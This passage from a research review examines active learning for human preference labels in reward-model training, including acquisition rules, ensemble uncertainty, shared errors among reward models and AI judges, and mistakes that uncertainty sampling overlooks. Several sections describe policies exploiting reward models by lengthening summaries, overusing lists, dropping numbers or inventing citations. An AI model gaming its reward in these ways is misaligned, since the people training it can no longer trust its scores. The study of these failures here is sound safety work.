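Error here means the error that remains after unlimited labels. Label efficiency can be 5 to 10 when this error is 5%, 2.5 to 5 when it is 10%, and at most 1.3 when it is 38%.

Mussmann and Liang checked the relationship on 21 public datasets from fields such as healthcare, ecology and physics, with up to 1,000 labels on each. Label efficiency had a correlation of 0.79 with the inverse of the error rate, and it was at least 3 wherever the error was below 10%. They also generated two clusters of points and varied the distance between them. Label efficiency stayed below 1.1 when the clusters overlapped so much that even the best classifier would get 21% of points wrong, and it exceeded 5 when they were far enough apart for an error of about 1%.

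Gleave and Irving's model matched the human label on only 62% of test comparisons, even after training on the full dataset. That is an error of 38%, so the formula predicts a label efficiency between 1 and 1.3 for the nearest-to-half rule. A saving that small could easily fail to show up in five runs.

The choice of judge matters because, by the same formula, label efficiency depends on how often judges agree. Two people who judge the same pair independently disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so if a is the average rate at which they agree, label efficiency is about 1/(2(1 − a)).

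| Who labels the pairs | Rate of agreement | Predicted label efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| People, in the range that Melo and colleagues give | 60% to 75% | 1.25 to 2 |
| The simulated rater in the Gemini Nano experiments | 62% | 1.3 |
| GPT-4, in Muldrew and colleagues' experiments | Over 90% | Over 5 |
| A program that always prefers the higher true reward | 100% | No limit |

An experiment with a very consistent simulated judge could therefore show a large saving that would mostly disappear with people.

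The formula covers only the benefit of picking close calls, and only for accuracy on typical pairs. Methods that also favor unfamiliar embeddings can save more labels than it predicts, as in Das and colleagues' example with one unusual prompt. Double Thompson sampling also saved far more than the formula predicts in the Gemini Nano experiments, but that test rewarded finding the best of 100 responses rather than accuracy on typical pairs.

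### Random pairs from the current policy

Fresh outputs avoid the limits of a fixed pool. Oh and colleagues tested selection on newly generated responses using online DPO, in which the model trains on each batch of labels before generating the next responses. They used four models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, and took prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness data and from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. Three reward models of varying quality and three sizes of GPT-5 judged the responses.

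Their active method combined entropy and margin, following Muldrew and colleagues. They measured progress by how often the judge preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's, averaged over three runs.

Random choice had a higher win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of model, judge and task, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. The largest gap among those six was on harmlessness, where Qwen3-1.7B reached 85% with random pairs and 66% with active selection. Many of the other gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. The results are strong evidence that active selection doesn't consistently help, but weaker evidence that it does harm.

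Active selection also took 181 seconds per cycle of labelling and training, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds for random choice. This is a serious drawback when the judge is another AI model. It matters less with human labelers, because the three extra minutes of computing are less than the five minutes that Gleave and Irving allow for a person to compare two summaries.

Oh and colleagues did find one possible benefit of active selection, which is that models may keep more of their general ability. They measured this by average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness with random pairs, accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With active selection it changed by less than half a point. The random runs varied by 14 to 16 points, which suggests that a few of them collapsed while the others were fine. In one collapse,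 Gemma-2B's average response shrank from 206 characters to nothing while its win rate rose above 70%, so a high win rate did not mean that the model was still useful.

They suggest that active selection may make fragile training more stable. In the full results, average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six of the 27 combinations with random choice and in three with active selection. In one of those three, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points with active selection but gained 1.1 with random pairs. With only three runs per combination, these counts are too small to establish a difference.

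Oh and colleagues argue that pairs from the current policy are already so relevant that the model learns nearly as much from random pairs as from selected ones. They tested only one active method, which used neither a ranking posterior nor an ensemble, so their experiment can't show that this holds for every kind of uncertainty.

### One ensemble with several acquisition rules

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) kept the source of uncertainty the same and varied the rule for choosing pairs. Thirty open-weight models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each answered about 60,000 prompts. An ensemble of twenty small networks on a frozen embedding gave every response a mean score m and a standard deviation s. A rule then picked one pair of responses for each prompt, and Qwen3 235B, a large language model, judged which was better.

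The researchers compared several rules:

- **InfoMax** picks the pair with the widest interval for the predicted preference, so it is close to the variance rule.
- **Double Thompson sampling** pairs two likely winners, as in the Gemini Nano experiments.
- **MaxMinLCB** picks the response with the best worst-case prediction against any rival, and pairs it with the rival it is least certain to beat.
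- **Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS)** pairs a likely winner with a likely loser.
- **DeltaUCB** picks the pair with the largest plausible gap in quality, m₁ − m₂ + β(s₁ + s₂), where β is 1 or 2.
- **MaxMin** uses no uncertainty estimate. The judge scores all thirty responses, and the rule keeps the best and the worst.
- **DeltaQwen** uses neither an uncertainty estimate nor a judge. It always pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version, and assumes that the larger model's response is better.

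They used each set of pairs to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a new reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model. The fine-tuning column averages four benchmarks covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat. The next column shows results on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. The last column is the difference between the judge's average scores for the preferred and rejected responses, on a scale of 1 to 5.

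| Rule | Fine-tuned model | Reward model | Quality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 | 0.96 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | +0.297 | 0.51 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 | 0.27 |
| MaxMinLCB | +0.016 | +0.230 | 0.18 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.312 | 2.78 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 | 2.59 |
| MaxMin | +0.111 | +0.318 | 3.32 |
| DeltaQwen | +0.137 | +0.100 | 1.63 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 in fine-tuning and 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as noise. By that standard, InfoMax, which chooses purely by uncertainty, produced a worse fine-tuned model than random choice and a reward model of about the same quality. On three other collections of prompts, InfoMax again produced worse fine-tuned models than random choice. Its reward models were slightly better on two of those collections and clearly worse on the largest, where they gained 0.306 compared with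 0.360 for random choice.

InfoMax did badly because it often selected responses from small, older models. These models sometimes answer well and often fail, so the ensemble's estimates are least certain for their responses. InfoMax's selections averaged 3.4 in quality, compared with 4.0 for random choice. Double Thompson sampling found excellent responses, but a model learns little from training on the difference between two excellent responses.

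DeltaUCB's lead in the table is less secure than it looks. When the researchers repeated the process with five random seeds, its average gains were 0.101 for fine-tuning and 0.282 for the reward model. The fine-tuning gain is still about twice that of random choice, but the reward model gain is almost the same as random choice achieved in its single run. The researchers also tuned each active rule's settings on the benchmarks they report, whereas random choice had none to tune.

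That gain also depends on the training algorithm. IPO and SimPO are alternatives to DPO that learn from the same kind of pairs. With the full dataset, DeltaUCB gained 0.126 under IPO, against 0.123 for random choice, and 0.175 under SimPO, against 0.166. These differences are within the variation between repeated runs. The advantage was larger with fewer labels. Under DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DeltaUCB or DRTS outperformed 60,000 random pairs, a label efficiency of at least 6. For reward models, the active rules needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full dataset without active selection, a label efficiency of only 1.5.

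The sixfold saving probably does not come from uncertainty. Suppose two responses have mean scores of 3 and −3, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, and two others have mean scores of 0.5 and −0.5, each with a standard deviation of 1.5. With β = 1, DeltaUCB scores the first pair 6.4 and the second 4, so it picks the first. But the ensemble already gives the better response in that pair a 99.7% chance of winning, so a label will probably reveal nothing new. DeltaQwen produced the best fine-tuned model in the table without any labels. The policy seems to benefit mainly from training on pairs of one good and one bad response, even when no human is needed to tell them apart.

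Melikidze and colleagues did not test a rule that picks the largest m₁ − m₂ and ignores s, which would have shown how much uncertainty adds to DeltaUCB. They did show that the range of candidates matters. Performance fell substantially when DRTS could choose only among the fifteen largest models, but a pool of the five largest and five smallest did almost as well as all thirty. Responses from a single policy usually differ much less in quality than responses from large and small models. This may be why the margin rule, which also favours large predicted gaps, did not help Oh and colleagues.

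### Comparisons in control tasks

The evidence from simulated robots is more favourable to choosing by uncertainty. Gleave and Irving report that the ensemble used by Christiano and colleagues (2017) improved label efficiency in about three-quarters of the tasks tested. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared the rules more systematically on a four-legged walking robot, with ten runs for each rule. Choosing by the variance of an ensemble and choosing by the entropy of one model's prediction both beat random choice. An ensemble was therefore not essential, because the entropy rule, another form of nearest-to-half, needs only one model. Spreading the queries over many kinds of behaviour worked no better than random choice.

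The labels came from programs that imitate human habits. One makes a mistake 10% of the time, another gives more weight to the end of a clip, and a third calls two clips equal when their rewards are close. With 2,000 queries to that third program, the uncertainty rules received more ties than random choice but still trained better walkers. Close pairs may not have wasted labels here because a tie from this program is reliable evidence that two clips have nearly the same reward. The answer would be much less informative if the program had to pick one of them at random. Letting people answer "equal" might recover some of the information in close pairs.

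The benefit varies by task, as Lee and colleagues point out for design choices in general. *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from people with conflicting preferences, improved only modestly when it chose the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than it needed. For a fixed number of queries, how much behaviour each query showed mattered more than which clips it compared.

The best acquisition rule also varies between studies. Zhou and Biyik tried three rules with five sources of uncertainty. Mutual information was the only rule with which every source did at least as well as it did with random queries. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* combined two sources, ensembles and dropout, with two rules, disagreement and mutual information. The best combination was an ensemble with disagreement.

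### Why the results differ

Some of the conflict comes from the source of the candidate pairs. Oh and colleagues drew their random pairs from the current policy, which makes them hard to beat. This doesn't fully explain the conflict, because the ensemble in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* still beat random pairs drawn from the current policy. But Oh and colleagues used the margin within a single model instead of an ensemble, so the two studies disagree less about uncertainty than their results suggest.

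An active rule often has another useful property besides its uncertainty estimate, such as favouring high scores, recent behaviour, unfamiliar prompts or large gaps in quality. If random choice lacks that property, comparing the two doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from uncertainty. A fairer baseline would keep the property and remove only the uncertainty estimate. Dwaracherla and colleagues compared their method with Boltzmann exploration, which also favours high scores, and Melo and colleagues tested a version of their method without the ensemble. In both cases the uncertainty estimate still helped. Hu and colleagues, however, found that random pairs of recent clips beat a standard method that used an ensemble.

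A third difference is the measure of success. In the *ActiveUltraFeedback* table, DeltaQwen produced the best fine-tuned model but the worst reward model. Double Thompson sampling did best in the Gemini Nano experiments, but it did worse than random choice when Melikidze and colleagues used its pairs as training data for other models. A developer who wants an accurate reward model may therefore need a different rule from one who wants a good policy.

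Policy quality can also be a poor test of a reward model. Zhou and Biyik trained policies on D4RL, a collection of tasks for training robots on recorded behaviour, and found that reward models from all the active methods produced about equally good policies. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* had earlier reported that, in many tasks from the same collection, policies trained with every reward replaced by zero or another constant were at least as good as those trained on the true rewards. When a useless reward works that well, similar final policies are weak evidence about whether one method chose better queries.

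Simulated judges add a further complication, because they are usually more consistent than people. Lee and colleagues found that existing methods often performed poorly once their simulated teachers gave wrong answers. Among the studies with human labels, the results are mixed:

- Gleave and Irving found no gain, and neither did Zhou and Biyik with labels from crowd workers.
- The small maze test in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* was inconclusive.
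- Melo and colleagues saved labels on both Reddit posts and news summaries.
- Zhao and Jun predicted preferences more accurately than with random choice.

Both clearly successful studies trained small heads on a language model's frozen embeddings, while Gleave and Irving fine-tuned all of a much smaller model. Uncertainty may be easier to estimate with frozen embeddings, which could explain the different results, but the studies also used different rules and data.

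### Direct comparisons of the three sources

Most studies compare several rules for one source of uncertainty. The few that compare different sources, or different ways of using one source, mostly use control tasks.

| What the study compares | Study | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior and ensemble | Zhou and Biyik | Simulated control, simulated labels | The posterior predicted preferences better, but final policies were similar |
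| Ensemble and recent behaviour of one policy | Hu and colleagues | Simulated control, mostly simulated labels | Random pairs of recent behaviour did better |
| Uncertainty about rewards and disagreement between policies, from the same posterior | Lindner and colleagues | Simulated control, simulated ratings or comparisons | Policy disagreement did much better with ratings and slightly better with comparisons in a driving task |
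| Posterior over the last layer and a Bayesian neural network | Shen and colleagues | Language-model embeddings, reward models as judges | The last-layer posterior did better |

Zhou and Biyik compare a posterior with an ensemble most directly. Their posterior could supply many more plausible reward models than the five in the ensemble, but using the posterior still gave the best learning from a given number of labels when they limited every method to five. However, their networks were tiny compared with language models, and the ensemble lacked the randomised priors that later work relies on.

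None of these experiments compares a ranking posterior, an ensemble and policy disagreement on the same language model, with the same candidates, judge and number of labels. Such a test would also need to run each source with random queries, as Zhou and Biyik did, to separate the usefulness of the queries it chooses from how well its model learns.

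## Whether the estimates mark the reward model's actual mistakes

Researchers can test an uncertainty estimate on comparisons whose answers they already have, by checking whether the trained reward model is less certain about the ones it gets wrong. Gleave and Irving found only a weak link between uncertainty and error in their ensembles. *RewardUQ*, which a group at ETH Zurich released in February 2026, tests several kinds of estimate on larger models.

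### Four outcomes of a prediction

Every method in *RewardUQ* gives each response a score r and an uncertainty u, which define an interval from r − βu to r + βu. A prediction counts as confident if the two responses' intervals do not overlap, and as true if the preferred response has the higher score.

| | Preferred response scores higher | Other response scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals do not overlap | Confident true | Confident false |
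| Intervals overlap | Unconfident true | Unconfident false |

The confident-false rate is the share of all test pairs in the top-right cell, so it needs to be read alongside accuracy. If a model is right on 80% of pairs and has a confident-false rate of 5%, a quarter of its mistakes have low estimated uncertainty.

To rank methods, *RewardUQ* combines the two confident rates, CT and CF, with the accuracy W:

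score = CT / (W + α(1 − W)) − CF / ((1 − W) + αW), with α = 0.2.

This score is a poor measure of whether uncertainty marks mistakes. Suppose the model with 80% accuracy is confident on half of its correct predictions and a quarter of its wrong ones. It scores 0.40/0.84 − 0.05/0.36 = 0.34. A model with the same accuracy that is confident every time scores 0.80/0.84 − 0.20/0.36 = 0.40. The first model ranks lower even though it flags three-quarters of its mistakes and the second flags none.

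Intervals can also overlap when the scoring heads agree on which response is better. Suppose three heads give response A scores of 1, 2 and 3, and response B scores of 0, 1 and 2. Every head prefers A by exactly one point, so disagreement is zero under the variance rule. Yet intervals of two standard deviations either side of the mean run from 0 to 4 for A and from −1 to 3 for B, so the prediction counts as unconfident. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that pulls each head's scores towards zero, which should reduce such differences between the heads' overall score levels. Even so, the confident-false rate may understate how often the heads agree on a mistake.

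### What the comparison found

*RewardUQ* tests four sources of uncertainty:

- an ensemble of 20 small networks on a frozen embedding
- an ensemble of 8 LoRA adapters
- 20 passes with dropout through a model trained with DPO, using its implicit scores
- a Bayesian linear head, which is the Laplace posterior described earlier, without the factors p(1 − p)

The researchers built these on Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and on Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen3 models already trained further on about 26 million preference pairs. Because of the computing required, the LoRA and dropout versions were no larger than 4 billion parameters. The researchers trained each method on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and ran the final test on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models.

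The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model made more difference than the choice of method. Both methods that use a frozen embedding did much better when they started from a Skywork model than from plain Qwen3, and LoRA and dropout beat them on plain Qwen3.

This partly settles the earlier dispute about linear heads. A posterior over the last layer depends heavily on the embedding, as critics say, but supporters are also right that it can compete with more computationally intensive methods when the embedding is good. However, a Skywork embedding is good partly because of those 26 million preference pairs, so a developer who starts from one has already benefited from far more labels than active learning would collect.

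Larger models brought diminishing returns in the ranking score, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. In the appendix, the confident-false rate falls with model size, but more slowly than the confident-true rate rises. Even when the confident-false rate falls, the remaining mistakes can be harder to find. In a hypothetical case where accuracy rises from 80% to 90% and the confident-false rate falls from 5% to 4%, the share of mistakes made with confidence rises from 25% to 40%.

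The methods look better on calibration, which compares predicted probabilities with how often each outcome occurs. The average gap stayed below 0.10 in all configurations, and the corresponding error for the confidence bounds stayed below 0.04. But calibration is an average over pairs with similar predictions. If a model gives 1,000 pairs a prediction of 0.97 and the labels agree on 970, it is perfectly calibrated on those pairs, even if the other 30 all involve responses with invented citations. A policy trained with this model could then learn to invent citations.

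Comparisons between methods also depend on β, which controls how wide the intervals are. The researchers set it to 2 for the small networks and for dropout but to 0.5 for the Bayesian head, and a smaller β makes more predictions count as confident. They deliberately did not use any of the estimates to choose queries or train a policy, so that they could study the estimates in isolation.

### Shared and individual error

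An ensemble can be confidently wrong because disagreement measures only part of its error. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work this out for reward models and AI judges. For responses to one prompt, let q(y) be the true quality of response y. In the simplest version of their analysis, member j gives it the score

r_j(y) = q(y) + c(y) + u_j(y),

where c is the error that all members share and u_j is the member's individual error. Suppose these parts are independent and average zero over the responses, and every individual error has the same variance. With J members,

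variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) × Var(u).

Disagreement here is the variance of the members' scores around their average. It depends only on the members' individual errors (u), which averaging reduces, and not on their shared error (c), which averaging leaves unchanged. The correlation between two members' errors is Var(c) divided by the total, Var(c) + Var(u). In the table, this total is always 1, so all the members are equally accurate on their own.

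| Correlation | Members | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement | Equivalent number of independent members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 4.8 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.2 |

In each row, error and disagreement add up to 1, so if two ensembles have equally accurate members, the one whose members agree more has the larger error. Going from five members to a hundred barely reduces the error at a correlation of 0.8. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* uses a hundred members, which gives a more precise estimate of the variance between members, but that variance still does not reflect errors that the members share.

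Comparisons depend only on differences between scores, so a shared error does harm only if it favours some responses to a prompt over others, such as long ones over short ones.

Disagreement could still point to mistakes indirectly. The models in the ensemble may make both large shared errors and large individual errors on outputs unlike anything in the labelled data, and their disagreement would then be a useful warning. Afrin and Shihab add that disagreement can identify ambiguous prompts and examples whose labels would probably change the ensemble. However, their formulas do not require shared and individual errors to rise together, so experiments are needed to test whether they do.

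The problem extends beyond reward models. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that ensembles and Bayesian methods leave bias out of their estimates of epistemic uncertainty. In one demonstration, they fitted an ensemble to a curve that is hard to learn on one side, where the data contain almost no noise. Regularisation, which discourages complicated fits, made all the networks miss the curve on that side in the same way. The ensemble's epistemic uncertainty stayed low there, and its estimate of the noise rose to account for the misses. A reward model could similarly treat its own systematic mistakes as disagreement among people, which mutual information would then subtract.

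They also object that most methods capture only some of the variation between plausible models. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) agrees that an ensemble trained repeatedly on the same data reflects only the randomness of training. In its experiments, however, this randomness seemed to account for most of the variation, which may be why such ensembles often work well. Resampling the labels would capture the rest of the variation, but not the bias.

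### Why scores alone cannot reveal the shared error

A cleverer statistic than the variance might seem able to recover the shared error from the members' scores. Afrin and Shihab prove that none can without further assumptions. Write e_j = c + u_j for member j's whole error, so that r_j = q + e_j. Take any function h(y) that averages zero over the responses, and define

q′(y) = q(y) + h(y) and e_j′(y) = e_j(y) − h(y).

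Adding q′ and e_j′ gives q + e_j = r_j for every member and every response. The scores are therefore identical in both cases, and so is anything computed from them alone, including variance, mutual information and the choice of any acquisition rule that uses only the scores. But the true quality differs by h, and so does the error of the average, so it is impossible to tell from the scores which case holds.

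Pair 3 from the earlier example shows how large the difference can be. All five models scored output A about 3.5 above B, and these ten scores would be the same whether the models were right or wrong. If A is better by 3.5, the models have made no error. If nine people in ten would choose B, then B is better by about 2.2, and every model has made an error of 5.7 in favour of A.

The proof leaves two ways to identify the reward model's mistakes: outside evidence and assumptions. A human label on the pair is outside evidence, and so are the labels used in training. But the training labels constrain scores on other pairs only if people's preferences on one pair carry over to another. That is an assumption about people and about the model's features, and it can fail in exactly the cases where the members share a mistake.

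### How much error real models share

Measuring shared error requires a reference for true quality, and an imperfect reference distorts the result. Afrin and Shihab show that random error in the reference looks like error that all the models share. Suppose the models' errors are independent, each with a variance of 1, and the reference has an independent error with a variance of 0.5. Subtracting the reference from each score makes any two models' errors appear correlated at 0.5/1.5, or 0.33, although the true correlation is zero. A reference that makes the same mistakes as the models hides their shared error.

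Afrin and Shihab compared four real reward models from three families with a reference model from a fourth family. The four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent models, which corresponds to an average correlation of roughly 0.5. Some of that correlation may come from the reference model. The rank correlation between two possible references was 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

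Studies of language models as judges can use trusted labels instead. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested five open-weight models with two prompt styles each, and three leading models from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examined a panel of nine judges on 1,000 items.

| Models | Number | Average correlation of errors | Equivalent number of independent models |
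|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models (Afrin and Shihab) | 4 | About 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Open-weight judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Leading judges from three companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |

All nine judges were right on 290 items and wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one item would have had nine wrong answers. Of the 341 items that the judges got all right or all wrong, 15% were mistakes. About half of the confusions on the 51 items came from answering "contradiction" too often.

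More accurate judges did not make more independent errors. The three leading judges in Hossain and colleagues' test were right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but they made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *OSReward* (2026) reports that the best judges of computer-using AI agents also failed on the same hard cases, and that a majority vote among the top three beat the best single judge by only about a point.

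These judges differ more from one another than the members of a typical reward-model ensemble, which share a pretrained model and often a frozen embedding. Hossain and colleagues also trained two judges from the same Qwen model with different random seeds. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge to the panel was equivalent to adding only 0.11 of an independent judge.

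An average correlation can also hide mistakes that only a few models share. Hossain and colleagues found that when a group of judges shared a weakness that the others lacked, the measured correlation could fall even as majority votes became less reliable. Members with a low average correlation may therefore still fail together on a particular kind of output.

### Ensembles with different pretraining

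If ensemble members share errors because they share a pretrained model, pretraining each one separately should help. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this at a scale few later studies have matched. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and the sample of text they learned from. Fine-tuning each one five times on the same task gave 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, holding helpful dialogues and writing factually accurate news summaries. The first two used human preference labels.

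On held-out Reddit comparisons, the 25 largest models had nearly identical accuracy, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They disagreed more when one of them chose among new outputs. When a reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its picks an average score of 2.88. Models with the same pretraining gave those picks 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. For a randomly chosen summary, all three figures were 0.67. Comparison with the differently pretrained models thus revealed an overestimate of 0.53, while the models with the same pretraining revealed only 0.25 of it because they shared the rest of the error.

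Eisenstein and colleagues then combined five reward models at a time by averaging their scores, and used the average to pick the best of 64 summaries of a Reddit post. The chosen summary beat the starting model's summary 90.0% of the time when the five models had different pretraining seeds, and 87.3% when they differed only in fine-tuning seeds. A single reward model reached 85.3%. The judge was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those preferences, also favoured the ensembles over single models.

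Different pretraining did not remove the shared flaws, which became obvious once policies had trained on the scores:

- In helpful dialogue, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of the responses in the preference data looked like that.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied passages about twice as long from the original.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which reduces the risk of a factual error but also makes them less informative.

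Policies trained on individual members of the ensemble developed the same habits as policies trained on the whole ensemble. No human raters judged these outputs, but Eisenstein and colleagues treat the habits as exploitation of the reward model because the habits go far beyond anything in the preference data. For example, people slightly preferred longer summaries, but the trained policies wrote summaries much longer than the ones people had preferred.

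They suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They expect dropout and epistemic neural networks to have the same weakness, though they did not test either. Randomised priors make a high uncertainty estimate more likely far from the training data, but only by increasing the part of the error that differs between members.

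Training ensemble members to differ can also help. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) tracked an ensemble's uncertainty as a policy moved away from its starting point. With ordinary LoRA adapters, uncertainty rose quickly at first, which made it hard to tell good outputs from those of a policy that had over-exploited the reward model. Penalizing similarity between adapters made uncertainty rise more gradually throughout training. This suggests that uncertainty can follow the policy's drift, even though it does not measure the error the members share.

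### The same split in posteriors and policies

The earlier example of invented citations, which the embedding did not record, is a case of shared error in a posterior over a linear head. Suppose the true quality is

q(y) = w*·φ(y) + m(y),

where w* is the best possible set of weights and m(y) is the part of quality that the embedding φ cannot express. A draw w from the posterior then has the error

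w·φ(y) − q(y) = (w − w*)·φ(y) − m(y).

The first term varies from draw to draw, but every draw has the same −m(y). The posterior's variance includes only the first term.

More labels make the imbalance worse. They narrow the posterior, which shrinks the first term, but they cannot change m while the embedding stays fixed. Suppose m has a variance of 0.2 and the first term starts at 0.8, so the correlation between two draws' errors is 0.2. Once labels cut the first term to 0.05, the total error is much smaller, but the correlation rises to 0.2/0.25, or 0.8. The reward model's uncertainty is then a poorer guide to its remaining mistakes. The same can happen in an ensemble of heads on a frozen embedding. Retraining the language model underneath could shrink m, which may partly explain why frozen methods in *RewardUQ* did so much better when they started from a Skywork model.

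Policy disagreement misses pair 3 for the same reason, and would still miss it if each reward function had small errors of its own. If those errors shifted each function's margin for A by up to one point in either direction, all five would still score A 2.5 to 4.5 points higher than the other output, and every policy would learn to prefer A.

The common starting point of language-model policies adds to the problem. With the usual penalty for drifting away from the reference policy π_ref, the best policy for reward function r_j satisfies

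ln[π_j(A)/π_j(B)] = ln[π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] + (r_j(A) − r_j(B))/λ,

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The reference term is the same for every policy, and so is the shared error inside r_j. Only the individual errors can make the policies differ. If the starting model almost never writes B, the policies may all avoid it even when some of the reward functions favour it. Policies built on separately pretrained models would also differ in π_ref, which could expose some of these mistakes, but developers would have to pay for several pretrained models.

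## How uncertainty-driven queries can pass over confidently wrong regions

An uncertainty estimate that leaves out shared error becomes a safety problem when it also decides which outputs people see. The argument for worrying about this has four premises:

1. Some of the reward model's mistakes have low estimated uncertainty.
2. The acquisition rule ranks pairs by estimated uncertainty and sends people the pairs at the top.
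3. The labelling budget runs out before the rule reaches the pairs with low uncertainty.
4. Only a label on those pairs would correct the mistakes.

If all four hold, the mistakes outlast the labelling effort and the policy trains on them.

The first premise is well supported. Muldrew and colleagues' margin rule found many pairs on which the model was confidently wrong according to GPT-4, and errors that all plausible models share don't increase the spread between them. The second premise holds for the variance, mutual-information and nearest-to-half rules, and for DUO. Double Thompson sampling wouldn't compare the two outputs of pair 3 either, because every model scores B far below A. The margin rule is the clear exception. The third premise depends on the size of the budget, and the fourth is the most disputed.

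### A pool of 1,000 pairs

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 unlabelled pairs and the budget covers 200 labels. The reward models disagree about 300 of the pairs, and their average prediction favours the wrong response on 120 of these. On each of the other 700 pairs, every model gives the same response a 0.97 chance of winning, and the models favour the right response on 680 of them. On the remaining 20, as with pair 3, people would choose the other response nine times in ten.

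The variance rule uses all 200 labels on the 300 disputed pairs, so it labels none of the 20 confidently wrong ones. Random selection labels 4 of those 20 on average (200 × 20/1,000), and the chance that it misses all of them is below 0.98²⁰⁰, or 1.8%.

Random sampling may label a few confidently wrong pairs without making the mistakes easy to recognise. About 140 of the random labels fall on confident pairs. The models judge 136 of these correctly, but about four of those labels still contradict them, because people choose the less popular response 3% of the time. The four labels on confidently wrong pairs add about 3.6 contradictions. A developer would therefore see about eight contradictions where the models predicted about four. An excess this large could occur by chance roughly 6% of the time, so it is a reason to look closer but not proof of a problem. The variance rule gives no such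 warning, because it collects no labels on confident pairs.

Random choice also loses its advantage when mistakes are rarer. If the pool contained only two confidently wrong pairs, labeling 200 random pairs would miss both 64% of the time.

A per-prompt quota can weaken the third premise. Asghari and colleagues' method labels one pair for every prompt, even if the ensemble agrees about all 120 candidate pairs. On such a prompt, small differences in variance decide the choice, so a confidently wrong pair has some chance of being labeled. A rule that ranks pairs across the whole pool would skip the prompt.

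### Why average accuracy can hide the problem

Before any new labels, the models in this example are right about 860 of the 1,000 pairs. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 labels chosen by variance would halve the mistakes on disputed pairs, while 200 random labels would remove a sixth of those mistakes and half of the confident mistakes.

| | Mistakes on disputed pairs | Confident mistakes | Accuracy |
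|---|---|---|---|
| Before labelling | 120 | 20 | 86% |
| After 200 labels chosen by variance | 60 | 20 | 92% |
| After 200 random labels | 100 | 10 | 89% |

The variance rule gives higher accuracy but corrects none of the confident mistakes. It would be the worse choice if a confident mistake did more than four times as much harm as an ordinary one.

One reason to expect such a difference is that every wrong pair lowers accuracy by the same amount, while the effect on the policy grows with the mistaken gap between the two scores. By the earlier formula for the best policy under a drift penalty, with λ = 1, a mistaken gap of 0.2 multiplies the policy's odds of writing the worse output by 1.2, and the mistaken gap of 3.5 in pair 3 multiplies them by 33.

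Rare mistakes are even easier to overlook. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes a classifier that finds hate speech on the web so that advertisers can avoid it. Fewer than one web page in 1,000 contains hate speech, so a classifier that labeled every page harmless would be more than 99.9% accurate. If the classifier correctly labels 95% of the pages in each class, a reviewer who checks pages at random has to read about 20,000 to find one that contains hate speech but was labeled harmless. About 1,000 of those pages will be harmless ones that the classifier wrongly flagged. Even one missed page can seriously damage a company whose advertisement appears beside it.

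Like uncertainty sampling, random choice would probably miss a fault this rare with a budget of a few hundred labels. The fault would also barely change the reward model's measured accuracy.

### Missed clusters and unknown unknowns

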